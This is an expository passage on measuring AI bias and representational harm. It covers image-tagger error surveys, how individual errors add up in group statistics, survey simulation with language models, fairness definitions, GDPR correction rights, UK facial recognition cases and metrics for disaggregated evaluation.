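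The results for experiential harm were different. In one survey, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found errors, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In another, 300 people used the same scale to rate how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed errors made them feel. The second survey covered 40 stereotyped objects and 20 neutral ones. The table gives the average differences in points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A positive number means people rated the reinforcing errors as worse.

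| Comparison | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing vs neutral, 100 people | 1.06 (0.64 to 1.47) | 0.18 (−0.23 to 0.59) | 0.62 (0.32 to 0.91) |
| Reinforcing vs violating, 100 people | 0.73 (0.31 to 1.14) | −0.16 (−0.58 to 0.26) | 0.28 (−0.01 to 0.58) |
| Reinforcing vs neutral, 300 people | 0.67 (0.55 to 0.79) | 0.33 (0.21 to 0.45) | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) |
| Reinforcing vs violating, 300 people | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.38) | −0.34 (−0.46 to −0.22) | −0.04 (−0.13 to 0.05) |

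Women found errors that reinforced stereotypes worse than neutral ones in both surveys, by roughly a point or less on the ten-point scale. The effect among men was smaller, and in the first survey it was indistinguishable from zero. The 2023 draft breaks down the first survey by object. Among women, the gap between reinforcing and neutral errors was about the same for errors that reinforced stereotypes about men, such as a false necktie on a man, as for those that reinforced stereotypes about women.

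This evidence is weaker than the random experiment in one respect. Each person rated several types of error and knew the question was about harm, so they may have drawn distinctions they would not have made while scrolling through an album. The researchers compare the rating task to reading about such errors in the news.

### Lipstick on men

In the larger survey, men found stereotype-violating errors worse than reinforcing ones. To find out why, the researchers separated the 13 stereotyped objects that people can wear, such as lipstick, necklaces and ties, from the other 27. For objects that people don't wear, women still rated reinforcing errors 0.49 points worse, and men rated the two types about the same. For wearable objects, men's ratings shifted 0.94 points towards violating errors being worse, and women's shifted 0.69 points in the same direction.

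The 2023 draft separates women's items from men's. Its figures imply that men rated a feminine item wrongly tagged on a man about 1.0 points worse than the same item wrongly tagged on a woman. Women also rated the error on a man as worse, but by only about 0.4 points.

Wang and colleagues offer two main explanations. One is precarious manhood, the idea that men have to keep proving their masculinity and feel anxious when something threatens it. The other is transphobia, here a negative reaction to somebody whose clothes or make-up don't seem to match their gender. Both are plausible, but the survey did not measure either. Some of the men may have been thinking of times when people mocked them for looking feminine. The researchers also had not planned this analysis before collecting the data, so the study needs to be repeated.

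### Should developers weight errors by harm?

If some errors are worse than others, developers could weight each type by how harmful it is and try to reduce the weighted total. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a possible, though simplified, starting point. In the 2023 draft, they warn that developers who only count errors may reduce the total while increasing the number of harmful ones.

Suppose a tagger makes 100 mistakes on pictures of women, wrongly tagging an oven 40 times and a bowl 60 times. An update reduces the total to 80, with 60 false ovens and 20 false bowls. If a false oven counts three times as much as a false bowl, the weighted total rises from 180 to 200, so the update makes things worse. If it counts twice as much, both versions score 140, and at any lower weight the update is an improvement. The choice of weight can therefore decide which version a developer releases.

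The survey ratings cannot be used directly as these weights, because a rating of 6 need not mean twice as much harm as a rating of 3. Other measures might not settle the matter either. *Fairness with Respect to Stereotype Predictors* (2025) notes that researchers measure stereotyping and other representational harms by many criteria, which can conflict.

A more serious objection is that reported distress may come from prejudice. If developers took the ratings at face value, they would treat a false "lipstick" tag on a man as worse than one on a woman. The obvious way to avoid that error is to set a higher threshold for tagging lipstick on men, but the software would then more often miss men who are wearing it. A measure meant to protect people from stereotypes would enforce the stereotype that men don't wear lipstick and erase the men who do.

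Wang and colleagues treat reports of harm as evidence that needs interpretation. In the 2023 draft, they say developers should give less weight to distress that expresses transphobia or anxiety about masculinity, and more to the experiences of certain marginalised groups. They draw on the philosophical idea that people who face a kind of injustice are often better able to recognise it, and that others tend to discount what they say. In the 2025 version, they are more cautious and ask researchers to think critically about why people report harm.

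This is a reasonable answer, but researchers then cannot set the weights from a survey without a moral judgment about whose distress should count. Giving priority to women's ratings would not be enough either, since women also objected more to feminine items on men. Transgender and gender-nonconforming people have the most at stake here. The researchers did not recruit non-binary people, because the survey platform allowed them to recruit only by "male" or "female". They also did not analyse transgender participants separately.

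Simple averages have a similar problem when the affected group is small. In the larger survey of distress, 32 of the 300 participants were Black. If the same people had rated the "gorillas" tag, the average would mostly have reflected the feelings of people the tag does not insult. Developers would do better to look at the affected group's answers separately and ask for reasons. The objection to the gorilla tag rests on a history of racist abuse that anyone can check, whereas an objection to lipstick on men may rest only on the belief that men shouldn't wear it.

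### What one short exposure can show

The experiment on beliefs took about ten minutes. Wang and colleagues warn that its result does not prove such errors are harmless, because stereotypes may build up over years and from many sources. They think long-term observational studies would detect pragmatic harm better. But their experiment is not evidence for a cumulative effect either. Small changes in belief might add up, or users might learn to ignore the tags.

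Distress could also accumulate. Wang and colleagues compare these errors to microaggressions, small slights that add to a larger pattern of harm. A woman who shrugs off one false "oven" label may feel differently after the fiftieth. Survey participants rated each type of error at a single point in time, so the results cannot show whether people become more upset or get used to the errors.

The experiment also made the errors unusually easy to spot by marking every photograph "In image" or "Not in image". A user can often see that a picture has no oven, but someone who sees a stranger in a white coat tagged "nurse" may be unable to tell that she is a doctor. Errors that viewers cannot check seem more likely to change what they believe.

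The subtitle experiment by Kadoma and colleagues showed that even brief exposure to errors can affect how people judge an individual. But their viewers were rating the man they were watching, while Wang and colleagues asked about women in general, and it probably takes much less to change someone's opinion of a stranger than their beliefs about half the population.

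## Errors about individuals and errors about groups

A system that describes individuals also describes the groups they belong to, because somebody can add up the results. A pollster who predicts a thousand votes will report what share of women backed each candidate, and a clinic that records a thousand patients' answers can count how many are in pain. The total can be exactly right when most of the individual records are wrong, or badly wrong when most of them are right.

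### How individual errors add up

Take a yes-or-no property, such as holding a certain opinion, and a group of N people. Some are true positives (TP), who hold the opinion and whom the system records as holding it, and some are true negatives (TN), who don't and whom it records as not holding it. The rest are false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Individual accuracy is the share of people the system gets right:

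individual accuracy = (TP + TN) / N

The error rate is the remainder, (FP + FN) / N. The signed group error instead compares two shares. The system records TP + FP people as holding the opinion, while TP + FN people really hold it, so:

signed group error = (TP + FP) / N − (TP + FN) / N = (FP − FN) / N

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) uses both measures to evaluate simulated voters. The signed error is the predicted share minus the actual share. True positives count towards both shares, so they cancel, and the signed error depends only on the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives. That difference can't be larger than the total number of mistakes, so the size of the signed error never exceeds the error rate. A system that is wrong about 15% of a group can misstate the group's share by anywhere from 0 to 15 percentage points.

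Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 hold the opinion.

| False positives | False negatives | People portrayed correctly | Portrayed share | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 85 | 61% | +1 point |
| 7 | 8 | 85 | 59% | −1 point |
| 14 | 1 | 85 | 73% | +13 points |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 60% | 0 |

The first three rows have the same accuracy, but in the third the system reports a large majority instead of a modest one. In the last row, the system records all 40 people who reject the opinion as holding it, and 40 of the 60 who hold it as rejecting it. A newspaper could still correctly report that 60% of the group hold the opinion, but a campaigner who used the same list to decide whom to visit would be wrong about four people in five. At most 80 errors can cancel here, because only 40 people can be false positives. If a group were evenly split, a system could be wrong about everyone and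 still get the share right.

Errors can also cancel between groups. The signed error for a whole population is the average of the groups' signed errors, weighted by group size. Suppose a second group of 100 includes 40 people who hold the opinion, and the system makes 1 false positive and 14 false negatives there. It portrays the second group's share as 27% and the first group's as 73%. Across both groups, it records 100 of the 200 people as holding the opinion, which is correct. Accuracy is 85% in each group, so comparing the groups' accuracy would not reveal a problem either. Yet the system portrays a 20-point difference between the groups as 46 points.

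Qi and colleagues found errors of this kind when a language model simulated votes in the 2016 US presidential election. The simulated Democratic vote share was off by only about 0.1 percentage points overall, but it was about 9 points too low among men and about 9 points too high among women.

Ekstrand and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic deviation from a target, without moral judgment, and "fairness" for whether people are getting the treatment they should. A signed error of 13 points is a bias in this sense, whether or not it is unfair.

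### Random and systematic error

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it generates words partly at random. When the question is repeated, a random error appears in only some of the answers, while a systematic error appears in all of them.

One common remedy is to ask several times and take the majority answer. Suppose a model predicts one woman's vote correctly 70% of the time. Taking the majority answer reduces the error rate from 30% to about 16% with five queries and about 2% with 25. But if the model is right about another woman only 30% of the time, taking the majority of 25 queries raises the error rate from 70% to about 98%. Repeating the query shows the model's usual answer, which helps only if that answer is correct. In the voter study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of people, so there was almost no random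 error to remove.

Errors that are systematic for each person can still cancel out across a group, as the 80 mistakes in the last row of the table could even if they recurred in every run. Random errors do not always cancel out. Suppose software mishears 15% of answers at random. In a group where 60 of 100 people say yes, it will on average turn 9 yeses into noes and 6 noes into yeses, so the recorded share will be 57%. If 90 people say yes, the recorded share will be 78%, which is 12 points too low. This noise pulls every share towards one half, so it distorts the results for near-unanimous groups the most.

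Taking the majority of a model's answers can even distort a group total that was right. If 60 of 100 people with identical profiles hold an opinion, a model that answers "yes" at random 60% of the time portrays the group's share correctly on average, but is right about only 52% of the people. If a developer takes the majority of many answers, the model says "yes" about everybody. That is the best guess about each person and raises individual accuracy to 60%, but it also raises the portrayed share to 100%.

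### A health survey with a corrected average

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far real answers can correct simulated ones. One source was a US health survey from 2015–16, in which about 8,500 people recalled everything they had eaten in the previous 24 hours, an average of 1,766 kilocalories. The researchers had four language models, all small by today's standards, generate a day's food for each person from details such as age, sex and income.

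When the models worked from these details alone, they missed the average by between 12% (Qwen) and 214% (Llama). Models trained on earlier answers from the same survey missed by an average of 7%.

To correct the average, the researchers took 100 people's real answers and compared them with the model's predictions for the same people. If a model's overall average is 2,500 kilocalories and it overshoots by 700 for the 100 people, a simple correction gives 1,800. The full method also has a weight, λ, between 0 and 1, that sets how much the predictions count:

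corrected average = λ × (average prediction for everyone else) + average over the 100 people of (real answer − λ × prediction)

This is the simple correction when λ is 1, and just the average of the 100 real answers when λ is 0. When λ was tuned to make the estimate as precise as possible, every method of generating answers gave an estimate within 4% of the true calorie average. But the tuned λ averaged only about 0.15, so most of the improvement came from the real people. The most helpful simulations added as much precision as 14 more respondents would have. That is useful if interviews are expensive, but far too little to replace the survey.

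The correction also changes only the average, so the error for each simulated person stays the same. Even the trained models, whose average was off by 7%, were off by 815 kilocalories for a typical person, nearly half of what people ate. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average, as false positives and false negatives do in a share.

More computing power would not fix this, because the models' inputs did not distinguish some of the people from each other. Krsteski and colleagues plot the intake of white women aged 66 to 70 who weighed 60 to 70 kilograms and followed no special diet. It ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories. If one woman ate 800 and another 2,200, a model that predicted 1,500 for both would get their average right but be off by 700 for each. More accurate predictions would require more information about the women.

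How much these individual errors misrepresent anyone is debatable. People eat different amounts from day to day, as the researchers point out, so one day's recall is a weak ground truth for a woman's usual diet. A wrong prediction about how she voted is a clearer case of misrepresentation, because she voted only once in that election.

Correcting the average for a whole population can make answers less accurate for some groups within it. When the researchers recentred the trained models' answers on the corrected average, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. The error fell in the other five subgroups they list. They warn that if the answers from real people are few or unrepresentative, the correction may pull everyone towards majority patterns. A separate correction for each group would avoid this, but it requires answers from real people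 in each group, and a random sample of 100 people will include about one member of a group that is 1% of the population.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran a similar comparison on a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation. They used 74 people's answers to predict how well 1,392 others told true claims from false ones. The best model's predictions correlated at 0.37 with people's real scores, which accounts for about 14% of the variation between people. Among the 215 conservatives, the correlation was 0.17, though that figure is imprecise because the group is small. Choi and colleagues could not score the correction method on individuals, because it produces one number per question, not a prediction for each person.

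### Similar people and correct answers

Individual accuracy is easy to confuse with individual fairness, an idea that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced to machine learning in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Ekstrand and colleagues trace the underlying rule, "treat like cases alike", to Plato by way of Aristotle. Dwork and colleagues expressed it as an inequality that must hold for every pair of people x and y:

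D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) lists the probability of each possible system output for person x, D measures how far apart two such lists are, and d measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand. If two applicants are nearly alike in every way that matters for a loan, their chances of getting it must be nearly equal.

This condition compares outputs with each other, whereas accuracy compares them with the truth. The model that answers 1,500 kilocalories for both women satisfies the condition but is wrong about both. A system that answers "yes" about everyone also satisfies it, whatever the truth. A system that gave the women's real figures, 800 and 2,200, would be accurate but would break the condition if only their profiles count towards similarity. If their appetites count too, the women are not alike, and the condition can allow different answers. Whether a system meets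 the condition therefore depends on the choice of d, which Dwork and colleagues left to the people responsible for each application.

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020), Reuben Binns argues that the principles behind individual fairness, which means treating like cases alike, and group fairness, which compares outcomes or error rates between groups, are compatible. Many researchers have assumed that the two conflict, which Binns attributes to applying fairness measures bluntly. If an employer's test gives lower scores to applicants from group B, the employer has to accept lower scores from that group to hire equal shares of both groups, so two people with the same score may get different answers. The right measure depends on where the unfairness comes from. If the test understates what group B applicants can do, equal scores don't mean equal ability,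 and an adjustment would treat like cases more alike.

Binns also separates individual fairness from what lawyers call individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to judge each case on its own merits. A system can satisfy individual fairness by treating everyone with the same profile in the same way, but it is still generalising about them, which individual justice forbids. A woman who objects that the model has no information about what she in particular eats is asking for individual justice.

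A blunt correction to a group's share can make individual records less accurate, as the hypothetical clinic's telephone line shows. The line recorded 30 of the 100 patients in group B as being in pain when 50 were. The clinic could correct the share by changing 20 of the 70 "no" records, picked at random, to "yes". About 7 of the changes would correct a mistake and 13 would create one, so accuracy would fall from 70% to about 64%. Some patients who had clearly said no would also be recorded as being in pain while others would not, for no reason. Improving the line's recognition of group B's speech instead could make both the records and the share more accurate.

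Binns's argument works well for the clinic, because the missing information is in the patients' answers. It helps less when nobody has the missing information, as with the identical profiles. The developer then has to choose between the best guess about each person and a realistic spread of answers across the group, and the choice should depend on how people will use the output.

### The right to correct a record

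Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals the right to have inaccurate personal data about themselves corrected. In March 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied it to recorded gender in a case known as Deldits (summarised in the Court's *GDPR and transgender identity*, 2025). VP, an Iranian national, obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of being transgender, with medical certificates stating that VP's gender identity was male. The Hungarian asylum authority nevertheless registered VP as female. In 2022 it refused to change the entry because VP had not provided proof of surgery.

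The court ruled that a national authority must correct the gender in a public register if it is inaccurate. Accuracy depends on why the authority collected the information. If the purpose was to identify VP, the register would appear to need the gender VP lives in, not the one assigned at birth, though the court left the Hungarian judges to verify this. Hungary could not use its lack of a legal procedure for recognising transgender people as an excuse. The authority may ask for reasonable evidence, such as a medical certificate, but never for proof of surgery.

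The judgment is useful beyond gender because it makes what counts as correct depend on the record's purpose. Article 16 can also help when a record is true but misleading. The extracts in *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), explain that people may have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement.

Later cases have continued in the same direction. On 12 March 2026, in a case concerning a Bulgarian woman who had moved to Italy, the court ruled against national laws that prevent citizens who have used their right to move within the EU from changing their recorded gender (Agence Europe, *EU country must allow citizen who has exercised right to free movement*). In another case, a claimant before Hungary's supreme court relied on Deldits in seeking to change the "sex" entry in the country's address register (EU Law Analysis, 2026).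 She argued that because the register records "sex", not "sex at birth", it should reflect the gender she lives in.

This right depends on a person finding out about the error, objecting and having evidence. Deldits concerned an entry in a register, and it does not settle whether people could demand that an AI system's prediction about them be corrected. Even if they could, a prediction such as a 30% risk of default may be hard to prove wrong. When a pollster overstates how many women support a party, nobody can use this right to have the figure corrected, because the claim is about women in general and not about an identifiable woman.

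Correcting individual records can make the overall picture of a group less accurate. In the earlier example of a group with 40 errors each way, if the opinion is embarrassing, the 40 people wrongly listed as holding it may all complain and get their records changed, while the 40 wrongly listed as rejecting it say nothing. Individual accuracy then rises from 20% to 60%, but the share of the group listed as holding the opinion falls from the correct 60% to 20%.

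### The duty to look for disparities

British law also has a rule that concerns groups. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to "have due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Edward Bridges relied on it when he challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition, software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on this point in August 2020, in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*.

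Bridges complained that the police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, although scientists had shown that such software can misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often. He did not allege that it was biased. A lower court had seen "an air of unreality" in this argument because there was no firm evidence of bias in the product the police used. The Court of Appeal held that this reasoning was backwards, because the duty exists to stop authorities from overlooking such information. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the underlying problem as deciding whether the government or the person affected must test an algorithm for discrimination. The court decided that this duty requires the government to do so.

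The police had figures from an officer who had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. People he classed as "white north European" accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the true ones, and he concluded that he had seen no bias. The court was not satisfied, because these figures covered only people who had set off an alert. Calculating a false positive rate also requires the number of people who walked past without setting one off, and the software deleted their data almost immediately to protect their privacy.

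The missing number, the share of passers-by from other ethnic groups, could have reversed the conclusion. About three of the false alerts involved people from those groups. If those groups made up 1% of passers-by, the software misidentified them about one and a half times as often as it misidentified white people. If they made up 10%, it misidentified them about a seventh as often.

The police also argued that a person checked every match before anyone acted on it. The court answered that people misidentify faces too, and that the police could not learn about possible bias in the software from this check. The manufacturer had said its training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but would not release the details. The court thought the refusal might be commercially understandable, but held that the police could not delegate their own duty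 to a supplier.

The duty governs how an authority reaches a decision, not what it decides, so a force could investigate properly, find a disparity and still meet the duty. The separate ban on discrimination might then apply, but a claimant would have to bring a different case. The only remedy in Bridges was a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. The duty also does not cover private companies acting for their own purposes, such as a pollster simulating voters. A check for disparities will not catch a system that is equally wrong about everyone.

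A later case shows that the ruling may do little to help an individual. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community volunteer, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him near London Bridge and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged the force's policy, arguing that it left officers too much freedom over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court dismissed their claim in April 2026 (*Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*). They made no claim under the equality duty, so the judgment does not affect that part of Bridges. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, calls this a missed opportunity and reports that Thompson intends to appeal.

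The rules for police use of facial recognition are likely to change. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026), the Home Office promises new safeguards to ensure fair use and an independent watchdog. Page points out in *Two cameras, two rules* that the consultation behind these plans proposed reforms only for law enforcement, which would leave out a shop that runs the same kind of software on its customers.

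## How uneven accuracy is measured

South Wales Police could not say whether their face recognition software made more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. Finding out requires a disaggregated evaluation, which reports a system's performance separately for each group instead of as one average. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on a series of choices, which *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) sets out.

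### Setting up an evaluation

The hypothetical clinic has to choose which groups to compare before it can check its telephone line, which asks patients whether they are in pain. It could group patients by a social category, such as ethnicity, or by something audible, such as accent. Social categories matter because they define some of the most disadvantaged groups, but it can be hard to establish which category a patient belongs to. Accent is closer to what the software responds to, but the clinic may learn little from comparing accents about how the line serves an ethnic group whose members speak in many different ways.

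The clinic then needs test calls and a ground truth for each one. Existing collections of recordings are cheap, but they may include few people from small groups. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran into this problem in *Gender Shades*, their 2018 study of software that guesses gender from faces. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one standard collection of pictures and 4.4% of another, so the researchers compiled their own collection from the websites of six national parliaments. The clinic could use its own calls, which would reflect real conditions, but staff would have to find out what each patient had actually said. Recruiting volunteers to call would give the clinic the most control but would also cost the most.

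The test also has to include people whom the system fails at an early stage. Face recognition software can identify a face only after other software has found one in the picture. Barocas and colleagues point out that if an evaluator uses only pictures in which the software found a face, the results leave out everyone it missed. The clinic would make a similar mistake if it left out patients who had hung up in frustration.

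The harm also depends on the type of error. At an office door with face recognition, a false negative locks out an employee, while a false positive lets in a stranger and mainly harms the employer. In the clinic, false negatives are probably worse because they record a patient in pain as comfortable. An evaluation that reports only one of these error rates will miss any disparity between groups in the other.

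Groups may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the system. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST found that face recognition software failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people. NIST noted that the reason might be a difference between the groups in how much time had passed between the two photographs. The clinic could rule out line noise as an explanation by testing only calls on clear lines, but it would then miss any disparity that appears only on noisy ones. It would learn more by testing every group on both kinds of line, but it would need many more calls.

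Finally, the clinic compares the groups and reports how uncertain the comparison is. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a clear hypothesis and account for everything else that could affect the result, from exploratory ones, which do not. They consider most well-known evaluations exploratory. A disparity found in an exploratory evaluation is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not establish the cause.

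### Gaps, ratios and worst groups

Once an evaluator has an error rate for each group, there are several ways to summarise how unequal the rates are. The gap is the highest rate minus the lowest, and the ratio is the highest divided by the lowest. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, takes every group into account. For K groups with error rates e₁ to e_K, it is:

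Gini = (sum of |eᵢ − eⱼ| over all i and j) / (2K × sum of all the rates)

It is 0 when all the rates are equal, and it rises as the errors concentrate in fewer groups. The three measures can rank the same systems differently:

| Error rates of the two groups | Gap | Ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 0.41 |
| 10% and 15% | 5 points | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| 4% and 30% (the clinic) | 26 points | 7.5 | 0.38 |

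The first system is the least equal of the three by the ratio but the most equal by the gap. A member of its worse-served group is ten times as likely to suffer an error, but that amounts to only nine more errors per thousand people, compared with 50 more for the second system. The gap is more useful for counting how many extra people a disparity affects, and the ratio is more useful for comparing two people's risks.

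The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts failures or successes. Error rates of 0.1% and 1% differ by a factor of 10, but the corresponding accuracies, 99.9% and 99%, differ by a factor of only 1.01. Barocas and colleagues cite a NIST report that recommends error rates partly because readers hardly notice differences between numbers close to 100%. If evaluators publish each group's error rate, readers can calculate whichever comparison they need.

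These disagreements occur in practice. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, asked small, openly available language models that can process images how likely it was that two pictures showed the same person. They compared four ethnic groups by false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that a model takes for the same person. On one benchmark, FaceLLM-8B, a model specialised in faces, had the smallest gap between groups, at 2 points. But its Gini coefficient of 0.092 was worse than the 0.059 of Qwen2-VL-2B, which was wrong about a third of the time. A model that makes many errors can therefore look fair if it makes them about equally often for every group.

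Ratios are also unreliable when errors are rare. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, examined two summary measures, one based on gaps and the other on ratios, using error rates for 126 algorithms. They found both hard to interpret. If the best-served group has no errors, the ratio requires dividing by zero, and this happens more often as evaluators split people into smaller groups. Howard and colleagues proposed a measure based on the Gini coefficient instead.

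The international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, calls for figures on each group but does not prescribe a single summary number, according to Öztürk and colleagues. It recommends using the same threshold (the similarity score above which the software declares a match) for everyone. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that choosing the best threshold for each group separately makes a system look fairer than it is. A camera at a border gate would normally use one threshold for everyone.

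None of these summaries shows the direction in which a system misrepresents a group. Worst-group error, the largest absolute error for any group, at least measures how far the portrayed share is from the real one. It is 20 points for the clinic, because the line understates the share of group B in pain by that much.

Equal error rates do not guarantee an accurate picture of each group either. A common standard called equalized odds requires every group to have the same false positive rate (FPR) and the same false negative rate (FNR). If a share s of a group really has the property, then:

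signed group error = FPR × (1 − s) − FNR × s

Suppose a system's false positive and false negative rates are both 10% in every group, so it is 90% accurate for everyone. If 20% of one group and 80% of another hold an opinion, the system puts those shares at 26% and 74%. It satisfies equalized odds, but it misstates both groups by 6 points and shrinks the difference between them from 60 points to 48.

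### Comparing whole sets of answers

A survey question often has more than two possible answers, so one error rate can't describe how far a simulated group is from the real one. Researchers then compare the two distributions, that is, the shares of people who give each answer. Suppose a real group splits evenly over five answers, and two models simulate it:

| Answer | Real group | Model 1 | Model 2 |
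|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Disagree | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Agree | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| Strongly agree | 20% | 30% | 5% |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. It equals the smallest share of people whose answers would have to change for the distributions to match. It is 10% for Model 1 and 30% for Model 2, so Model 1 looks better.

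Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far answers would have to move for the two distributions to match. For Model 1, 10% of people would have to move four steps, from one end of the scale to the other, an average of 0.4 steps per person. For Model 2, 30% would have to move one step each, an average of 0.3, so Model 2 is better by this measure. To calculate the distance for an ordered scale, an evaluator computes running totals of the shares in both distributions, starting from the first answer, and sums the differences between these totals, again ignoring their signs.

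Comparing average answers would also favour Model 2, because its average is exactly right, even though it portrays a group with many strong opinions as mostly moderate. Which mistake is worse depends on how the model is used. A campaign looking for its firmest opponents would find at most half of them with Model 1 and at most a quarter with Model 2.

Wasserstein distance treats every step on the scale as equally large, which is questionable for attitudes and makes little sense for unordered options, such as religions. When a question has only two possible answers, total variation is the absolute value of the signed group error. Neither distance measures whether a system is right about individuals.

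### Five approaches to measuring representational harm

The comparisons so far all need a correct answer, but an image tag can be correct and still demean someone. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* sorts the methods that researchers have used on image taggers into five approaches, of which comparing accuracy is only one:

- Incidence. Evaluators look for outputs that are bad whenever they occur, such as a racial slur, or "gorilla" on a picture of a Black person. They need to list these in advance, and no list will be complete.
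- Distribution. Evaluators compare how often different groups receive a tag, for example whether men get more tags about professions than women do. This can reveal a skewed portrayal even if every tag is true.
- Performance. Evaluators compare how accurate the system is for different groups.
- Perturbation. Evaluators change one thing about a picture, for instance by giving the person a wig, and see whether the tags change.
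- Internals. Evaluators examine the model itself, for example with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a tag.

Katzman and colleagues show that every approach can detect all four of their types of harm: reifying, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing groups. For erasure, an evaluator could find that the available tags include "Bible" but not "Quran" (incidence), or that the system names dishes from rich countries but tags dishes from poorer ones only as "food" (distribution). The evaluator could also find that the system recognises household objects less accurately in pictures from poorer countries (performance), or that it stops tagging someone as a person when an assistive device appears in the picture (perturbation). A saliency map might show that the system ignores wheelchair users when it tags a group as "people" (internals).

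Comparing accuracy across groups can also reveal more than one kind of harm. Lower accuracy in tagging women as doctors is evidence of stereotyping, and lower accuracy in tagging Black people as human is evidence of demeaning. Because an accuracy gap alone is not enough to identify the harm, researchers have to say which harm they mean and why the gap is evidence of it.

If developers find that Black and white football players receive different tags, they may reduce stereotyping by making the tags more alike. But doing so may also hide ways in which race has shaped the players' lives, which Katzman and colleagues count as a form of erasure.

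An early attempt to give one type of harm its own formula shows how much a measure can depend on assumptions. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, modelled stereotyping as a pull towards one supposedly typical member of a group. If p is a person's true score and c is the typical member's, the recorded score is:

recorded score = (1 − α) × p + α × c

Here α measures the amount of stereotyping, from 0, where there is none, to 1, where everyone in the group looks identical. If α is 0.5 and the typical member scores 90, two people who score 40 and 80 are recorded as 65 and 85. Both recorded scores are higher than the actual ones, and the difference between them is half as large.

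To calculate α, however, a researcher needs the true scores, which nobody can observe directly. Abbasi and colleagues suggest assuming that the groups would look much the same in an ideal world and using the majority's data as a guide. They acknowledge that groups sometimes do differ, as women are shorter than men on average. If a difference is real, a researcher using this method will mistake it for stereotyping.

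### Chance and the worst-served group

Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% for each of ten groups, and an evaluator tests 100 people from each. Chance alone typically moves a group's observed rate about 3 points up or down (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 100). Among ten groups, the largest upward deviation averages about 1.54 times that, or 4.6 points. The evaluator should therefore expect an observed error rate of about 14.6% for the worst group and between 5% and 6% for the best. The system would appear to have a gap of about 9 points, with the worst group's error rate more than twice the best group's, even though its true error rates are equal.

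With 1,000 people in each group, the expected worst rate falls to about 11.5%. The problem is therefore most serious for small groups, which are often the ones evaluators worry about most.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in all six summary measures they tested, including the gap and the ratio. The bias can also distort comparisons between systems or between characteristics. If an evaluator divides the same 5,000 people into 15 age groups and then into 40 language groups, the system will tend to look less equal by language than by age, even if the true differences are the same size. A developer might then make a model worse for everyone to fix a disparity that doesn't exist.

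For one measure, the variance of the groups' rates, the correction is straightforward:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups

In the ten-group example, the observed rates have an expected variance of 9 (3 points squared), and the average sampling variance is also 9. Subtracting the sampling variance from the expected variance correctly gives 0.

Evaluators also need to know how uncertain the corrected figure is. One common method, the bootstrap, draws new samples at random from the existing data and recalculates the figure each time. But redrawing adds more chance variation, so Lum and colleagues subtract that as well in what they call the double-corrected estimator. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true accuracy. The 95% intervals included the true variance in none of 1,000 runs without the second correction, and 99.7%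 of the time with it.

The researchers then trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Using the uncorrected method, they found clear differences between racial groups, and between age groups, in the share of high earners that the model correctly identified. After the double correction, these differences were no longer statistically significant. This does not show that the model was equally good for everyone, because some groups were very small. Only 0.9% of the test data, about 130 records, came from American Indian and Eskimo people, so the test could detect only a large disparity for them.

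The corrected variance shows whether performance differs between groups, but not which group has the problem. If an evaluator tests ten accurately portrayed groups separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look misrepresented. To account for this, the evaluator can require stronger evidence for each group, or shuffle the group labels many times to see how large the worst-group error gets by chance.

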